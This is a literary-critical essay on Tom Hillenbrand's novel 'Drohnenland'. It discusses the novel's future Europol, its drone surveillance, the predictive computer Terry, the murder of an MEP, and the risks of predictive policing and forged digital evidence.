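# Tom Hillenbrand's novel "Drohnenland": surveillance and predictive policing in a future Europe

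## The author, the murder case and the Europe of the novel

Tom Hillenbrand's *Drohnenland* (literally "drone country") is a German crime novel set in a future European Union where drones and data glasses record almost everything people do. Kiepenheuer & Witsch (KiWi) published it as a 432-page paperback on 15 May 2014, according to *Drone State*, KiWi's English page for foreign publishers. The narrator, Aart van der Westerhuizen, is a chief inspector at Europol, the Union's police, and tells the story in the first person and the present tense. The title page labels the book a "Kriminalroman" (crime novel), and despite its futuristic technology it opens like one. Van der Westerhuizen, already tired, stands over the body of a member of the European Parliament (MEP) in a wet field outside Brussels, and his superior wants the matter dealt with within two days.

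Hillenbrand, born in 1972, was a journalist before he turned to fiction. He studied European politics, trained at the Holtzbrinck school of journalism and ran a section at Spiegel Online, the news site of the weekly *Der Spiegel*. *Tom Hillenbrand*, a speaker's profile from the German internet conference re:publica, also lists degrees in political science and economics from Duisburg and a spell at the Financial Times Deutschland. His first novel was a culinary mystery about Xavier Kieffer, a chef in Luxembourg, and has six sequels, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. He has also written *Der Kaffeedieb* ("The Coffee Thief"), about spying in the seventeenth century, and, with Konrad Lischka, a history of role-playing games. After *Drohnenland* he wrote more science fiction, including *Hologrammatica* (2018), *Qube* (2020) and *Thanatopia*. *Nothing but a Vessel?*, by the literary scholar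 Heike Henderson, explains that people in the first two switch bodies at will. *Thanatopia* begins with two identical corpses in the Danube in 2095.

Hillenbrand's degree in European politics influenced *Drohnenland*. Much of the novel's comedy is about institutions, and the murder victim chairs the foreign trade committee.

### The Europe of the novel

The publisher, KiWi, dates the story to 2045. Nobody in the opening chapters names a year, but the date is plausible. Westerhuizen judges from the ornament on the victim's apartment block that it was built in "the late Twenties", and the building already looks past its best. These details would fit 2040 or 2050 about as well, so the exact year depends on the publisher's statement.

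The same page describes a continent where European institutions have replaced the national states in politics, defence and policing, and where the Union uses its authority with "uncontrolled brutality". Europe is a great power alongside Brazil, Korea and Japan. In the novel itself, the states survive but no longer handle serious crime. Prefect Jerôme Vogel, the head of Europol, speaks of thirty-seven member states and eight associated territories. The Bundestag still has a building in Berlin, and village policemen still turn out for a body before they panic and call Brussels. The real Europol supports national forces from The Hague and cannot arrest anyone, whereas Westerhuizen's Europol runs murder inquiries itself from the enormous Palace of Justice in Brussels, which it shares with the Union's criminal courts. Judges and police use different doors to address concerns about the separation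 of powers, a solution Westerhuizen considers sufficient.

Hillenbrand reveals Europe's changed borders mostly through asides. The victim, an Italian, had posed for a photograph beside the flag of a north Italian league, and Vogel implies that southern Italy is out of the Union and that nobody in Brussels misses it. Pictures of the Union's landmarks line the corridor to Vogel's office, including a "New" Brandenburg Gate and the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Buckingham Palace and Stonehenge hang right beside his door, which amuses Westerhuizen because Britain, Vogel says, has left the Union and the exit clause takes effect in six weeks. A vote on a new European constitution is also six weeks away, and the Commission president is nervous about it. Hillenbrand published the novel two years before the British referendum of 2016.

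The climate has changed more than anyone expected. According to KiWi, the Netherlands is permanently below sea level and Brussels has a subtropical monsoon with "moist sweltering heat". In the text, rain has fallen on Brussels for more than three weeks without a break, and water stands ankle-deep in the streets even though the city has had to install pumps in its sewers. The Flemish call this rain *Pruimenregen*, plum rain. The heat is less obvious, since a talking wardrobe in the dead man's bedroom reports an outside temperature of 21 degrees. Westerhuizen can smell the North Sea from a field that is well inland on today's map.

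Westerhuizen is evidently Dutch. He swears in Dutch, drinks genever, chews salted liquorice that his colleague finds inedible, and takes his coffee at the Café Amsterdam, where two cups cost him several 100-euro coins. In that bar he watches news pictures of a reception camp in Calabria. The refugees are starving Persians or Saudis, and men in protective suits check them with Geiger counters, which suggests a nuclear disaster in the Gulf that no one explains. A drunk at the next table wonders whether life without a homeland is still a life. "Not our border, not our problem," Westerhuizen growls, and the man goes back to his glass. Westerhuizen knows the remark is harsh, but Hillenbrand leaves the reader to connect it with the fact that Westerhuizen's own country is under water.

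Wars over resources form the background to the camps. The French edition's blurb, in SIDE's *Un monde de drones*, describes a world ravaged by fighting for control of the resources that remain usable. The most important of these wars in the novel is the Solar War in North Africa, where Westerhuizen served in the military police during what he calls the first Morocco crisis. The war's name and a passing mention of a solar-energy lobbyist among the victim's friends suggest a fight over desert power stations, though the early chapters do not make this explicit. They do show that Westerhuizen is ashamed of the war. When his colleague asks whether his side really fired high-velocity ammunition at civilians, he weakly answers "at terrorists" and changes the subject. The fighting continues, and Union troops in the south still lose weapons in attacks. One of those weapons may have killed the MEP.

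### The case

Westerhuizen is 47 and a widower; his wife came from Wales. He works with Ava Bittman, an analyst in her early thirties whose job is to put questions to Terry, Europol's investigation computer, and make sense of the answers. The dead man is Vittorio Pazzi, also 47, a rich and beautifully dressed Liberal from Merano. He had a discreet relationship with Peter Heuberger, an assistant to a Conservative MEP. (Spellings vary. KiWi's rights page has "van Westerhuizen", "Bittmann" and "Vito" Pazzi, and the German blurb in Digitalcourage's *Drohnenland*, from the online shop of a German digital-rights group, has "van der Westerhuizen" but again "Bittmann".)

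At 2.19 in the morning, a single bullet hits Pazzi in the back of the head in a disused field near Westrem, about 31 kilometres west of Brussels. He is found so soon only because an implant that monitors his vital signs calls an ambulance drone. Westerhuizen and Bittman then replay the killing many times in a virtual copy of the field, which Terry has computed from drone pictures. The gunman sat on the branch of a poplar 104 metres away, in darkness and pouring rain. He used a Jericho 42C, an Israeli assault rifle that only soldiers and police may carry, and Europol's database lists about two hundred of them as stolen. The barrel and ammunition are largely plastic, so bullets are hard to match to a particular gun.

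Westerhuizen is bothered by the gaps in the records. Both men must have come by car, yet no registered vehicle stopped on the road, and no registered drone had crossed the field for two days. Every licensed car in the country transmits its position, and the law requires the records to be kept indefinitely. Leaving so little trace takes skill, so he concludes that this is almost certainly a political assassination. The shot also puzzles him. A professional would have aimed at the upper back and kept firing to be sure, but this one fired once, at the head, which Westerhuizen puts down to arrogance.

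The case also has smaller oddities. Shortly before he died, Pazzi wrote a delayed message inviting Heuberger to dinner and booked a table for three, but Terry has no data on the third guest. Pazzi had also come home the evening before with a pack of playing cards. Westerhuizen opens a silver box in Pazzi's flat, expecting drugs, and finds a poker deck, a tarot pack and a collection of dice, some with eight, twelve or twenty sides. Such dice are used in role-playing games, a subject on which Hillenbrand had co-written a book.

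Vogel gives his inspector forty-eight hours to come up with enough of a story for the Commission, the Parliament and the press, even if the case is not solved by then. He wants the story to make the dead man look as boring as possible.

The rest of this plot summary follows KiWi's account. Westerhuizen identifies a suspect surprisingly quickly, but then finds growing evidence that someone has tampered with the digital trail, which makes the speed itself look suspicious. He learns that two more MEPs, one Swiss and one Portuguese, have also died in dubious circumstances, so Pazzi's death may be part of a series. Johnny Random, the most famous investigative reporter in the Union, points him to John Tallan, who runs the multinational that makes Specs, the data glasses that practically everyone, including Westerhuizen, wears to stay permanently online. Following this lead, Westerhuizen and Bittman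 get caught up in a conspiracy that threatens to destabilise Europe.

Neither KiWi's summary nor the blurb that Digitalcourage prints goes beyond the conspiracy. They don't reveal who ordered the killings, whether Tallan is guilty or merely next in line for questioning, or what happens to the two investigators. Henderson (2020), in *Techno thrillers, real life surveillance and data technology*, adds that the state in the novel executes children because a simulation of their future shows a life of crime. The "repression and violence" she finds in the book therefore extends well beyond one crooked company, though she does not say how the executions relate to Pazzi's murder.

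### A detective from an old film

Hillenbrand makes Westerhuizen deliberately old-fashioned, modelling him on the hard-boiled detective. American writers such as Dashiell Hammett and Raymond Chandler established the type between the 1920s and the 1940s, and Humphrey Bogart defined it on screen in *The Maltese Falcon* and *The Big Sleep*. The hard-boiled detective is a solitary, world-weary man who jokes about what he has seen. He often narrates his own cases, and the reader knows only what he knows. He investigates by visiting places and provoking people, and what looked like a private crime tends to lead him to people with wealth or political power.

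Westerhuizen dresses like a classic film detective, in a trench coat and a broad-brimmed rain hat, and a framed "Casablanca" poster hangs in his office. In that film, Bogart plays a bar owner in Morocco rather than a detective. Surrounded by refugees, the character insists that other people's troubles are no concern of his, but he turns out to care about them. Given Westerhuizen's war record and his remark in the café, the poster seems to be more than decoration. The novel also keeps some of the detective genre's less attractive conventions, notably in the way Westerhuizen looks at Bittman, describing her body before her intelligence.

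His colleagues regard all this as a quaint habit. When he asks to travel to Pazzi's home region, Vogel, the prefect, says that as a policeman he agrees one learns more on the spot, but he has thirty-seven countries to cover and too few officers. He calls wearing out shoe leather "a romantic fantasy from 2-D films" and gets Bogart's first name wrong. His argument is fair if the recordings are complete and accurate, because visiting the scene in person would then waste a morning.

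The plot removes the second of those conditions, because somebody can alter the record. An investigator who works only from the record will then find whatever the forger put there. Henderson, in a chapter on the novel, names among its themes the danger of "blindly trusting digital data that can easily be manipulated". An investigator who insists on seeing for himself has at least one source that nobody has edited. The old-fashioned hero therefore suits this story better than he would suit one about surveillance that was merely intrusive.

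However, what he sees sometimes comes to him through technology. In the virtual field he refuses to let Bittman fly him up to the gunman's branch and climbs the poplar by hand, quoting Conan Doyle on the obvious things that nobody notices. He learns that a reasonably fit man could climb it without equipment and that a shot from up there would have been extraordinarily difficult. But Terry calculates every branch he grips, and if the data were false he would be examining a forgery. He uses gadgets at the real crime scene too, rewinding the recording from his Specs to look at the mud on Pazzi's shoes. Henderson writes that the pitfalls of the virtual world oblige him to fall back on "intuition and human creativity". In her chapter she locates the chance of personal agency in the creative use of new technologies, which describes him better than a simple distrust of machines does.

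The visit to Pazzi's flat shows most clearly what legwork can still do. The forensic team is nearly finished, and its chief tells Westerhuizen to go away and look at the virtual copy later. The silver box is not yet in the copy when he opens it. He already knows to take an interest in playing cards because of Reza Yekta, the concierge downstairs, a Persian with a limited residence permit. When Westerhuizen asks him when he last saw Pazzi, Yekta begins reading out the building's surveillance log. Westerhuizen cuts him off, since Europol already has the log, and asks what he saw himself. To hurry Yekta along, Westerhuizen switches on the red recording light of his Specs, which have been recording from the start, and recites Yekta's home address.

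## How Europol watches, profiles and reconstructs in the novel

In the opening chapters, people get almost no warning that they are being recorded, apart from the red light that frightens Reza Yekta. Most of the data on Pazzi come from things that he and other people already own, wear or drive. Europol's drones gather the rest once a death justifies the expense.

### What the devices collect

The first record of the murder comes from an implant that Pazzi bought for his health. The implant calls a drone, which reaches the field within twenty minutes of the shot, and the police in Westrem hear of the murder at about 2.41. By the time Westerhuizen gets to his car, Terry has sent him the dead man's name, age and address, taken from biometric scans and an electronic signature. The implant also gives Europol the time of death to the minute.

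Europol's own Colibris, small camera drones whose name resembles the German word for hummingbird, then take over. They circle the corpse among floodlight drones and photograph it from every angle. Colibris also identify living people. When Westerhuizen arrives at headquarters, one flies round him several times and compares his face and walk with a database before the door opens. He passes three more security gates on the way to Vogel's office, walking slowly to give the scanners time. The Colibri in Pazzi's flat, however, needs a moment to distinguish the chief inspector from an art nouveau troll.

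Paul Leclerq, the head of the forensic team, has not sent out any Mollys, or molecular scanners, because he thinks they don't work in such bad weather. Westerhuizen orders them anyway and is at least partly right. The Mollys find particles from Pazzi's leather soles at the roadside, where his trail begins. On the poplar they detect traces of the gunman's clothes and equipment and a few molecules of the plastic strip that held his ammunition. They find no usable DNA, but no one says whether this is because of the rain.

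The countryside is a larger gap in the system. Leclerq grumbles that a survey drone passes over this Flemish village only once every leap year, so his team must record nearly everything afresh. KiWi's summary, in which millions of tiny drones record everything and everyone all the time, overstates the coverage here. Westerhuizen wants at least two square kilometres recorded, presumably more than an ordinary victim would get. He gets them by asking whether Leclerq would like to explain to Vogel why they had collected anything less for a dead MEP.

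Later in the book, Hillenbrand adds "mites", tiny bionic aircraft that look like flies. *Insect Technics*, an essay on insects and military technology, cites the novel for them.

Specs both collect data and display it to the police. Westerhuizen's pair measures the distance from the road to the body (153.34 metres) and later shows him Pazzi's bank balances as he walks through the flat. Wearers keep some control. Pazzi stopped using his Specs after booking the table for dinner, so there is no footage of his last minutes from his point of view. His flat has no indoor cameras either, which Westerhuizen takes to mean that he valued his privacy.

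Criminals have found ways to evade this surveillance. Bittman explains that a driver who disables his car's position signal will have police drones after him within an hour, so it is better to transmit the signal of another registered car. That works until somebody reports the original stolen. Smugglers use "hobo drones", about the size of a bucket, which cling to the underside of a train or lorry and shut down all their systems so that scanners have nothing to detect. Henderson (2020) argues in *Mapping the Future?* that models which rely completely on digital data can be "hacked and gamed". Both tricks are forms of gaming, because they make Europol's database wrong about what is on the road without anyone having to break into it.

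### What Terry infers

On the drive back to Brussels, Westerhuizen turns his windscreen into a display and asks Terry for a summary of Pazzi's life long enough to keep him awake until he arrives. Terry immediately compiles a biography covering Pazzi's wealthy business family, his economics studies in Milan and Uppsala, his four years in the Parliament and a newspaper's man of the year award. It shows pictures of Pazzi skiing and collecting a prize, then a speech on trade with Brazil that nearly puts Westerhuizen to sleep. So far, Terry has presented only what a good secretary could have compiled from public sources.

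Then he asks, crudely, whether Pazzi was gay. Pazzi had never made an official statement about it, but Terry reports that his manner of speaking, his choice of words, his taste in music, the places he frequented and "further data sources" suggest a homosexual inclination. When Westerhuizen asks how certain that is, Terry gives a probability of 95.1 per cent.

If Terry's probabilities are well calibrated, then among a thousand people to whom it assigns 95.1 per cent, about 951 are gay and 49 are not, but the figure can't be used to tell which group Pazzi belongs to. To establish that the probabilities are well calibrated, somebody would have had to check Terry's earlier guesses against the truth. This is easiest for people who have been open about their orientation and hardest for those who, like Pazzi, have kept quiet about it.

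The 95.1 per cent could also be read more weakly, as the accuracy of the method, meaning the share of gay men and of straight men that Terry classifies correctly. People often confuse this with the first reading. Suppose, for illustration, that one man in twenty is gay. Among a thousand men, Terry would correctly identify about 48 of the 50 gay men but would also wrongly identify about 47 of the other 950 as gay, so a positive result would be right only about half the time. Terry's wording favours the first reading, since it gives a probability for Pazzi himself, but Westerhuizen doesn't ask which is meant.

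He doesn't ask how much each kind of data contributed either, so he cannot know whether the result depends on a few bars or on a record collection. The result is also given to one decimal place, although "homosexual inclination" is a vague term.

The evidence about Peter Heuberger seems much more telling than taste in music, though Terry attaches no percentage to it. Terry marks him in a group photograph and points to patterns in private communications and to joint airport check-ins in Brussels, Berlin and Lisbon. Bittman later adds that Heuberger and Pazzi had dined alone together on 91 per cent of the recorded occasions, always outside the European quarter. By the third chapter Westerhuizen is calling Heuberger Pazzi's lover without qualification, which is very probably right, although no one has yet spoken to Heuberger.

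In *Virtuelle Investigationen*, Harst (2024) distinguishes two kinds of fingerprint in real investigations, and the distinction fits this scene well. A traditional fingerprint identifies with certainty the person who left it, even if it reveals nothing about when or why. The "fingerprint" that software uses to recognise a face is a pattern computed by comparison with countless other images, and it identifies somebody only with a certain probability. Terry's picture of Pazzi's private life is a pattern of this second kind. Harst also raises the problem of a judge who can no longer follow how an algorithm has evaluated the traces and has to trust that it works. Westerhuizen is in much the same position in his car, and it does not seem to trouble him.

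Westerhuizen is more sceptical when it comes to politics. Vogel has had Terry draw up a political profile of Pazzi, according to which 77 per cent of what he said in public and private agreed with the Liberal programme. That figure measures overlap, not probability. The profile also gives a 57 per cent chance that Pazzi would have voted for the new constitution, and Westerhuizen remarks that this is Terry's way of saying it doesn't know. The remark is fair, since 57 per cent is close to the 50 per cent of a coin toss.

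### What the law protects

When Westerhuizen asks about Pazzi's sexuality, the computer, Terry, replies that the Enhanced Privacy Act shields such data about MEPs from the authorities. Westerhuizen says that the man is dead and that this is a murder inquiry. Terry says it will log the access and note it in the court files, and that there must be an immediate investigative interest. It starts to cite Article 23 of the code of criminal procedure, but Westerhuizen interrupts, "Calm down." Terry asks him to rephrase the question. He repeats it, tells the computer to log whatever it likes, and gets his answer.

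The obstacle delays him for less than a minute. His argument is reasonable, since detectives do look for motives in a victim's private life, but nobody examines it. The officer who wants the data only has to say that an investigative interest exists. The log might embarrass him later if a court reads it, but he evidently doesn't expect one to.

Parts of Pazzi's email and most of his movements over the last twenty-four hours are sealed because of his office, and Westerhuizen needs a judge's order to see them. He has Terry file an urgent application to open everything. He takes approval for granted and expects the order in about two hours, when the early shift gets to work. Hillenbrand doesn't show a judge considering the request, but by the time Westerhuizen stands in front of Vogel that morning, all the data streams are open and the prefect has already used them.

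Even while the seal is in force, it protects less than it appears to. Before the law allowed anyone to read the emails, Terry inferred the relationship with Heuberger from communication patterns and check-ins, so the police had already learned what they would have looked for in them.

Heuberger has no such immunity, Bittman says, because he is a parliamentary assistant, and she finds him within moments. He took the 7.30 express to Berlin and is now in a Bundestag building with the MEP he works for. Terry gives an 87 per cent probability that he will return the same day, arriving at 18.33, and 10 per cent that he will stay for dinner at a named restaurant and a night at a named hotel. Europol also has all his calls and emails, so Bittman can tell that he does not yet know Pazzi is dead. Heuberger is a witness, and nobody has accused him of anything. Westerhuizen decides to catch him at the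 station that evening instead of issuing a summons. Heuberger will probably have heard the news on a crowded train by then, and Westerhuizen prefers to question witnesses when they are badly shaken.

While explaining the missing car, Bittman mentions in passing that the Enhanced Privacy Act also requires cars' location records to be kept indefinitely. The word "privacy" in the title is an easily missed joke, because the act provides politicians with a warning message while requiring a permanent file on drivers.

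### Inside the mirrored field

Mirroring turns all this material into a place that people can walk around in. The drones take hundreds of thousands of pictures, and Terry uses them to compute what the novel calls a three-dimensional orthomosaic. In surveying, an orthomosaic is a large image that software stitches together from overlapping aerial photographs and corrects for perspective, so that distances on it are accurate. Hillenbrand's version adds depth, weather and smell.

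To enter a simulation, Westerhuizen goes to a locked mirror room at headquarters, takes off his jacket and shirt, sticks an "escape patch" on his chest, lies back in a padded chair, pulls on a cap and inhales a drug called Hypnoremerol. He explains that one can enter without the drug, but that the sudden switch is about as good for the brain as changing gear without the clutch is for an old car, and that people who do it too often risk amnesia. He passes out while trying to decide whether the spray smells of raspberry or vanilla, and wakes in a camping chair in a tent that Bittman has put up beside the virtual road. He feels slightly sick inside the simulation and hungover afterwards.

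Inside the reconstruction, the investigators can do almost anything. Bittman replaces the rain with sunshine, then restores the original weather so that Westerhuizen can judge what Pazzi could have seen. Labels appear beside the wounds, and a red line traces the bullet back to its tree. She can freeze the victim, run him in slow motion or send him back to the road to start again. If Westerhuizen wants liquorice, she has to add it for him. People can also call the investigators while they are inside. Polite callers send a page boy with an old telephone on a tray, but Vogel shouts from behind the clouds.

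The timing of the copy matters more than any of these effects. The copy shows the field at 3.29, 70 minutes after the shot and 92 minutes before Westerhuizen arrived in person. No registered drone was overhead when the shot was fired at 2.19, so the drones recorded Pazzi only as a corpse, and everything Westerhuizen watches happen to the living Pazzi is a reconstruction.

| What the investigators see | What it rests on | What Terry supplies |
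|---|---|---|
| The body and the ground | Drone photographs taken after the murder | A continuous model in three dimensions |
| Pazzi's route from the road | Traces of his leather soles | His pauses and the directions in which he looks |
| His way of walking | Thousands of hours of video of a public figure | The same gait on this particular night |
| His stop to look at his Specs | The record of a message and a table booking | His posture, with head back and arms hanging |
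| The gunman on the branch | The bullet's path and traces on the poplar | A figure with boots, poncho and rifle but no face |
| The gunman's arrival | A trail from the road | An estimate that he came about an hour before Pazzi |

The evidence is much weaker in the last row than in the first, but everything in the simulated field looks equally solid. Pazzi lights a cigarette on his way to his death, which makes Westerhuizen a little envious. The forensic team presumably found the butt, though neither investigator mentions one. Harst warns that visualisations often seem more conclusive than their data justify, and that virtual models interpret as well as depict. Only the gunman's blank face shows that information is missing from the simulation. If Terry had given him an average face, the investigators might have found it hard to forget.

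Mirroring can also show the present. Westerhuizen says that for an ordinary corpse he would have had himself mirrored to the scene from home for a few minutes, given the forensic team some instructions and gone back to bed. The team would have to hear him, so the connection must be live, unlike the mirrored Pazzi field, which is frozen at 3.29. Vogel, who weighs 140 kilos, hardly leaves his chair any more because of the technology, and he wants the inquiries in northern Italy done the same way. Henderson describes an alternate reality that runs parallel to current time and space, and contrasts the almost unlimited mobility of data and simulations with the actual mobility of the people under surveillance.

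Vogel also allows Westerhuizen to operate in the mirror space as a "ghost". Normally only the secret service may do this, because it is expensive and uses a lot of computing power. The name suggests an invisible visitor, but the prefect does not explain it and Westerhuizen evidently does not need to ask.

### Detective, analyst and computer

Terry's full name is TEREISIAS, apparently after Tiresias, the blind seer of Greek myth. The English blurb for *Droneland* on Apple Books calls Terry "near-omniscient", but in practice it depends heavily on who is asking, normally Bittman. She murmurs her questions, listens, and turns the answers into something her colleague can look at. Most analysts are women and most detectives are men. The force attributes this to female intuition, though Westerhuizen recognises that explanation as a cliché.

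Besides interpreting, she makes her own judgements. When she says they are unlikely to find the murder weapon, Aart asks whether that is Terry's opinion. "Says me, Aart," she answers, and adds, without giving a percentage, that it is a rotten case. He quietly admits that he has the same feeling.

Westerhuizen often notices what an answer leaves open. When Terry finds no record of a vehicle stopping near the field at the relevant time, Westerhuizen adds, "At least no registered one." The database would look the same whether the road was empty or an unregistered vehicle had stopped there. The mud on Pazzi's shoes supports his suspicion, since a long walk in the rain would have left more of it. Westerhuizen also finds a way around the limits of his Specs, which cannot determine whether the Giacometti statues in Pazzi's living room are genuine. He asks for a description of one of the works, learns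 that the original is in a private collection in São Paulo, and concludes that Pazzi's is a copy.

Westerhuizen also checks witnesses' memories against camera footage. He wants the concierge's own account, but after Yekta has described the playing cards, he sends the recording to Bittman and asks her to compare it with the building's cameras.

Westerhuizen and the computer, Terry, agree about the shot itself, and this may be where they are most likely to be wrong that morning. To check Westerhuizen's view that a professional would have aimed at the upper back, Terry searches records of police forensics, mafia killings and attacks by separatists and terrorists for fatal shots from between 50 and 300 metres. It puts the probability at 93 per cent, and Westerhuizen is pleased to have a number for what he already believed. But the figure concerns where professionals aim, and the evidence in the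 field shows only where the bullet went. Neither Westerhuizen, who thinks the gunman was arrogant, nor Bittman considers that a man on a wet branch in the dark might have aimed at the back and hit too high.

Vogel intends a new, still secret version of Terry, which is "much more independent", to work directly with the detectives. An analyst will mediate between them at first, but probably not later. Vogel is extremely impressed by the early tests. Westerhuizen's only stated worry is how this will affect love lives at Europol, where most detectives sleep with their analysts. On the phone to Bittman a few minutes later, he considers telling her about the new version but decides against it.

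## Prediction, falsified evidence and state power

Vogel's plan to do without analysts would leave fewer people at Europol able to question Terry. *Drohnenland* offers three separate reasons to doubt Terry: a prediction may condemn someone who would never have committed a crime, somebody may have altered the recordings, and the people in charge may use the system for their own ends. More accurate predictions would spare some innocent people but would not stop a prefect from misusing the system.

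### Prediction

Henderson mentions in a parenthesis in her 2020 blog post that the novel's police state executes children when a simulation of their future shows a life of crime. This is the worst act anyone reports of that state. She does not say who orders the executions, how old the children are or whether the public knows. Her wording also leaves open whether Hillenbrand shows such a killing or only has a character describe one. No such killing happens in the opening chapters. Henderson has published two scholarly studies of the novel, so the executions are almost certainly in it, but it is unclear how prominent they are.

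In the opening chapters, the police use prediction routinely, and it seems to work. Marquez, a detective who has spent weeks investigating a smuggling ring, tells Westerhuizen that the smugglers have switched from human couriers to drones because Terry's predictive software now identifies couriers before they have even half hidden the goods in their bodies. This fits the definition of predictive policing in *To Preempt a Thief* (Andrejevic, 2017): the use of data-mining tools "to predict and preempt criminal activity".

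The police can check a prediction of this sort by searching the courier. Terry's forecast that Heuberger will reach Brussels at 18.33 is even easier to check, since Westerhuizen only has to be at the station. But if the state executes a child for a predicted crime, nobody can find out whether the child would have committed it. Officials who had seen Terry succeed with couriers and trains might well trust its predictions about children too, even though none of those had been confirmed.

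Milder measures cause the same problem to a lesser degree. *Jetzt wird's kriminell*, an article in the German youth magazine fluter, describes the real case of a Black man named McDaniel, whom police had previously caught only smoking cannabis and gambling. Officers came to his home and told him that he would "probably" offend soon if he was not careful. The police can credit their warning if he then stays out of trouble, or their forecast if they arrest him, although they may have caught him only because they were watching him. Berliner Gazette's *Absolutizing Prevention* argues more generally that some of the crimes police claim to have prevented might never have happened anyway.

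Even a good test can wrongly flag many innocent people. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the novel, that 1 per cent of a million children will become serious offenders, and that a test identifies 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. The test would correctly flag 9,500 children and wrongly flag 49,500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will become serious offenders | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
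| Will not | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 children whom the test flags, 49,500 (84 per cent) are innocent. The test wrongly flags only one innocent child in twenty, but innocent children outnumber future offenders by ninety-nine to one. For most of the flagged children to be future offenders, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent. For 99 per cent of them to be future offenders, it would have to fall to about one in ten thousand, and the state would still execute some 96 innocent children.

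The number of serious offenders would still fall from 10,000 to 500, and the state could announce that it had abolished 95 per cent of serious crime. A much worse test, which flagged half of all the innocent children, would produce the same fall. A statistician could estimate how many innocent children had died, but not identify them, by comparing the number of executions with the old crime rate. This assumes that the old rate would have continued, which becomes harder to defend with every year the programme runs.

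The calculation is a much stronger objection to harsh, irreversible measures than to prediction itself. Henderson herself concedes that targeted interventions before a crime "sound like a fruitful promise". If the state tutored the 59,000 children instead of executing them, the 49,500 mistakes would mostly waste tutors' time. The objection would also no longer hold if a simulation were almost infallible, though one could still object that the child has not done anything yet.

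Fiction may also make such systems look more capable than they are. In the introduction to *Narrative der Überwachung*, a volume on surveillance stories, Hauptmann, Hennig and Krah (2020) summarise an argument by Thomas Christian Bächle, one of the contributors. He says that people credit techniques such as predictive policing with special power because they imagine digital surveillance as all-knowing, although the techniques are not always reliable. *Drohnenland* could be criticised for encouraging this belief, at least at the beginning. Terry's software has put human couriers out of business, and no one mentions a traveller whom the police searched without finding anything.

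The executions are more disturbing when compared with an older image of surveillance, the guardian angel, which Hennig and Krah discuss in the volume's chapter on types of surveillance story. Manufacturers began to produce guardian angel pictures in large numbers around 1880, and the pictures were common in bedrooms from 1920. They show an unseen angel watching over a child on a rickety bridge, and the angel's mere presence seems to guarantee the child's safety. Hennig and Krah argue that surveillance in general puts the people it watches in the position of this child, who cannot recognise danger and needs protection. In the novel, as Henderson describes it, the people being watched have themselves become the danger.

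### Falsified evidence

The novel's "about this book" page opens with two questions. Why interview witnesses when a hard disk already holds all their movements and conversations, and why visit crime scenes that police drones have already photographed? These are sensible questions for an overworked police force. Vogel says he has fewer officers than the Paris city government has dustmen. Every hour Westerhuizen spends questioning people at their homes is taken from another case.

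If detectives accept this reasoning and stop questioning witnesses and visiting scenes, they also stop collecting evidence that could contradict the recordings. Somebody who can alter the recordings can then frame an innocent person without bribing a witness or planting a knife. He can add that person's car to recordings of the road to Westrem, and the police will find the owner themselves. The plot in KiWi's summary follows this pattern, since a suspect turns up incredibly quickly and evidence of tampering emerges only afterwards.

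An incomplete record is safer than a forged one, because detectives can see that something is missing. Westerhuizen becomes suspicious in the field because Terry has no record of a car for either Pazzi or the gunman. If the database had contained a false car, he might quickly have had a name and no reason to look further. While climbing the poplar, he complains that virtual forensics makes one forget the obvious, meaning that the murderer, unlike Bittman, could not fly. A forged recording would be harder to notice than this oversight, because it would presumably contain nothing impossible.

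The Giacometti statues in Pazzi's flat illustrate the difficulty. A 3-D printer has made them from the same alloy as the originals, using measurements accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, and Westerhuizen sees no real difference between these copies and the sculptures in a museum. He identifies one as a copy only by asking where the original is. Digital evidence calls for the same approach. If a forgery is good enough, studying it more closely will not help, and the detective has to find out who has held the recording since it was made. (Westerhuizen learns where the sculpture is from a database, so even here he is trusting a record.)

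A defender of the system could fairly reply that one witness can lie, forget or give in to a threat, whereas a forger would have to change dozens of separate recordings of the same street in the same way. Suppose, as an illustration, that a forger has a one in ten chance of altering any given recording without detection. If five organisations each keep their own recording and the forger's chances with each are independent, he succeeds with all five only once in 100,000 attempts. Reza Yekta's memory of a pack of cards is much less reliable than five such recordings, and Westerhuizen is right to have it compared with the camera footage.

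The reply holds as long as the recordings really are independent and somebody compares them. In the novel, Pazzi's implant, the cameras in his building, the cars and the police drones all produce their own data, which provides some of the necessary variety. But Europol copies the material, and Terry combines it before a detective sees it. If a forger can edit Terry's version, five recordings are no harder to falsify than one, unless someone goes back to the building for the original. A forger who changes the signal at its source doesn't need to edit any recordings. Every untampered receiver along the road will misidentify a car that transmits another car's identity, and their agreement will make the mistake look more certain.

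The reply is also weaker in the countryside, where there may be only one recording or none. No other evidence would contradict the deletion of a car from an otherwise empty road, whereas a car added to a busy street could conflict with other evidence in dozens of ways.

The system's accuracy in ordinary cases can also be a poor guide to its accuracy in politically important ones. Even if only one recording in a million is false, forgers would concentrate on cases like the murder of an MEP six weeks before a constitutional vote. A detective should therefore trust the recordings least in such cases, where his superiors also want a quick result. Henderson's warning against blind trust in digital data applies most strongly to these cases.

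### State power

People in Brussels call Europol's officers "Jacobins" after the Jacobsplein, the square outside the police entrance to the Palace of Justice, and Westerhuizen insists that they mean it as a compliment. The original Jacobins dominated France during the Terror of 1793 and 1794, when revolutionary tribunals sent thousands of people to the guillotine. The nickname is unfortunate for a police force that shares a building with the criminal courts, and Hillenbrand surely intends the joke, even if his narrator pretends to miss it.

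Vogel, the head of the police, is a Conservative, and Pazzi was deputy leader of the rival Liberals. Within hours of the court unsealing Pazzi's data for the murder inquiry, Vogel has used his private remarks to estimate how he would have voted on the constitution. Vogel has an excuse, because a political murder may have a political motive. But he now also has an analysis of a rival party's deputy leader, and no one in the scene asks what else he might do with it. The material does not stay with the murder investigators either. Kaczynski, who works on the smuggling case, can get the main points of the Pazzi file from Terry whenever he likes, and Westerhuizen suspects that he is reading it on his Specs while he pretends to ask.

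Bad institutions are partly to blame. A stricter judge and a prefect without a party card would help even if all the drones kept flying, and a parliament could extend the special legal protection for MEPs to everyone else. But the archive also makes abuse much easier, because Vogel can look up Pazzi's politics with one query to Terry. Without it, he would have had to send officers to ask Pazzi's friends, and one of them might have talked to a newspaper.

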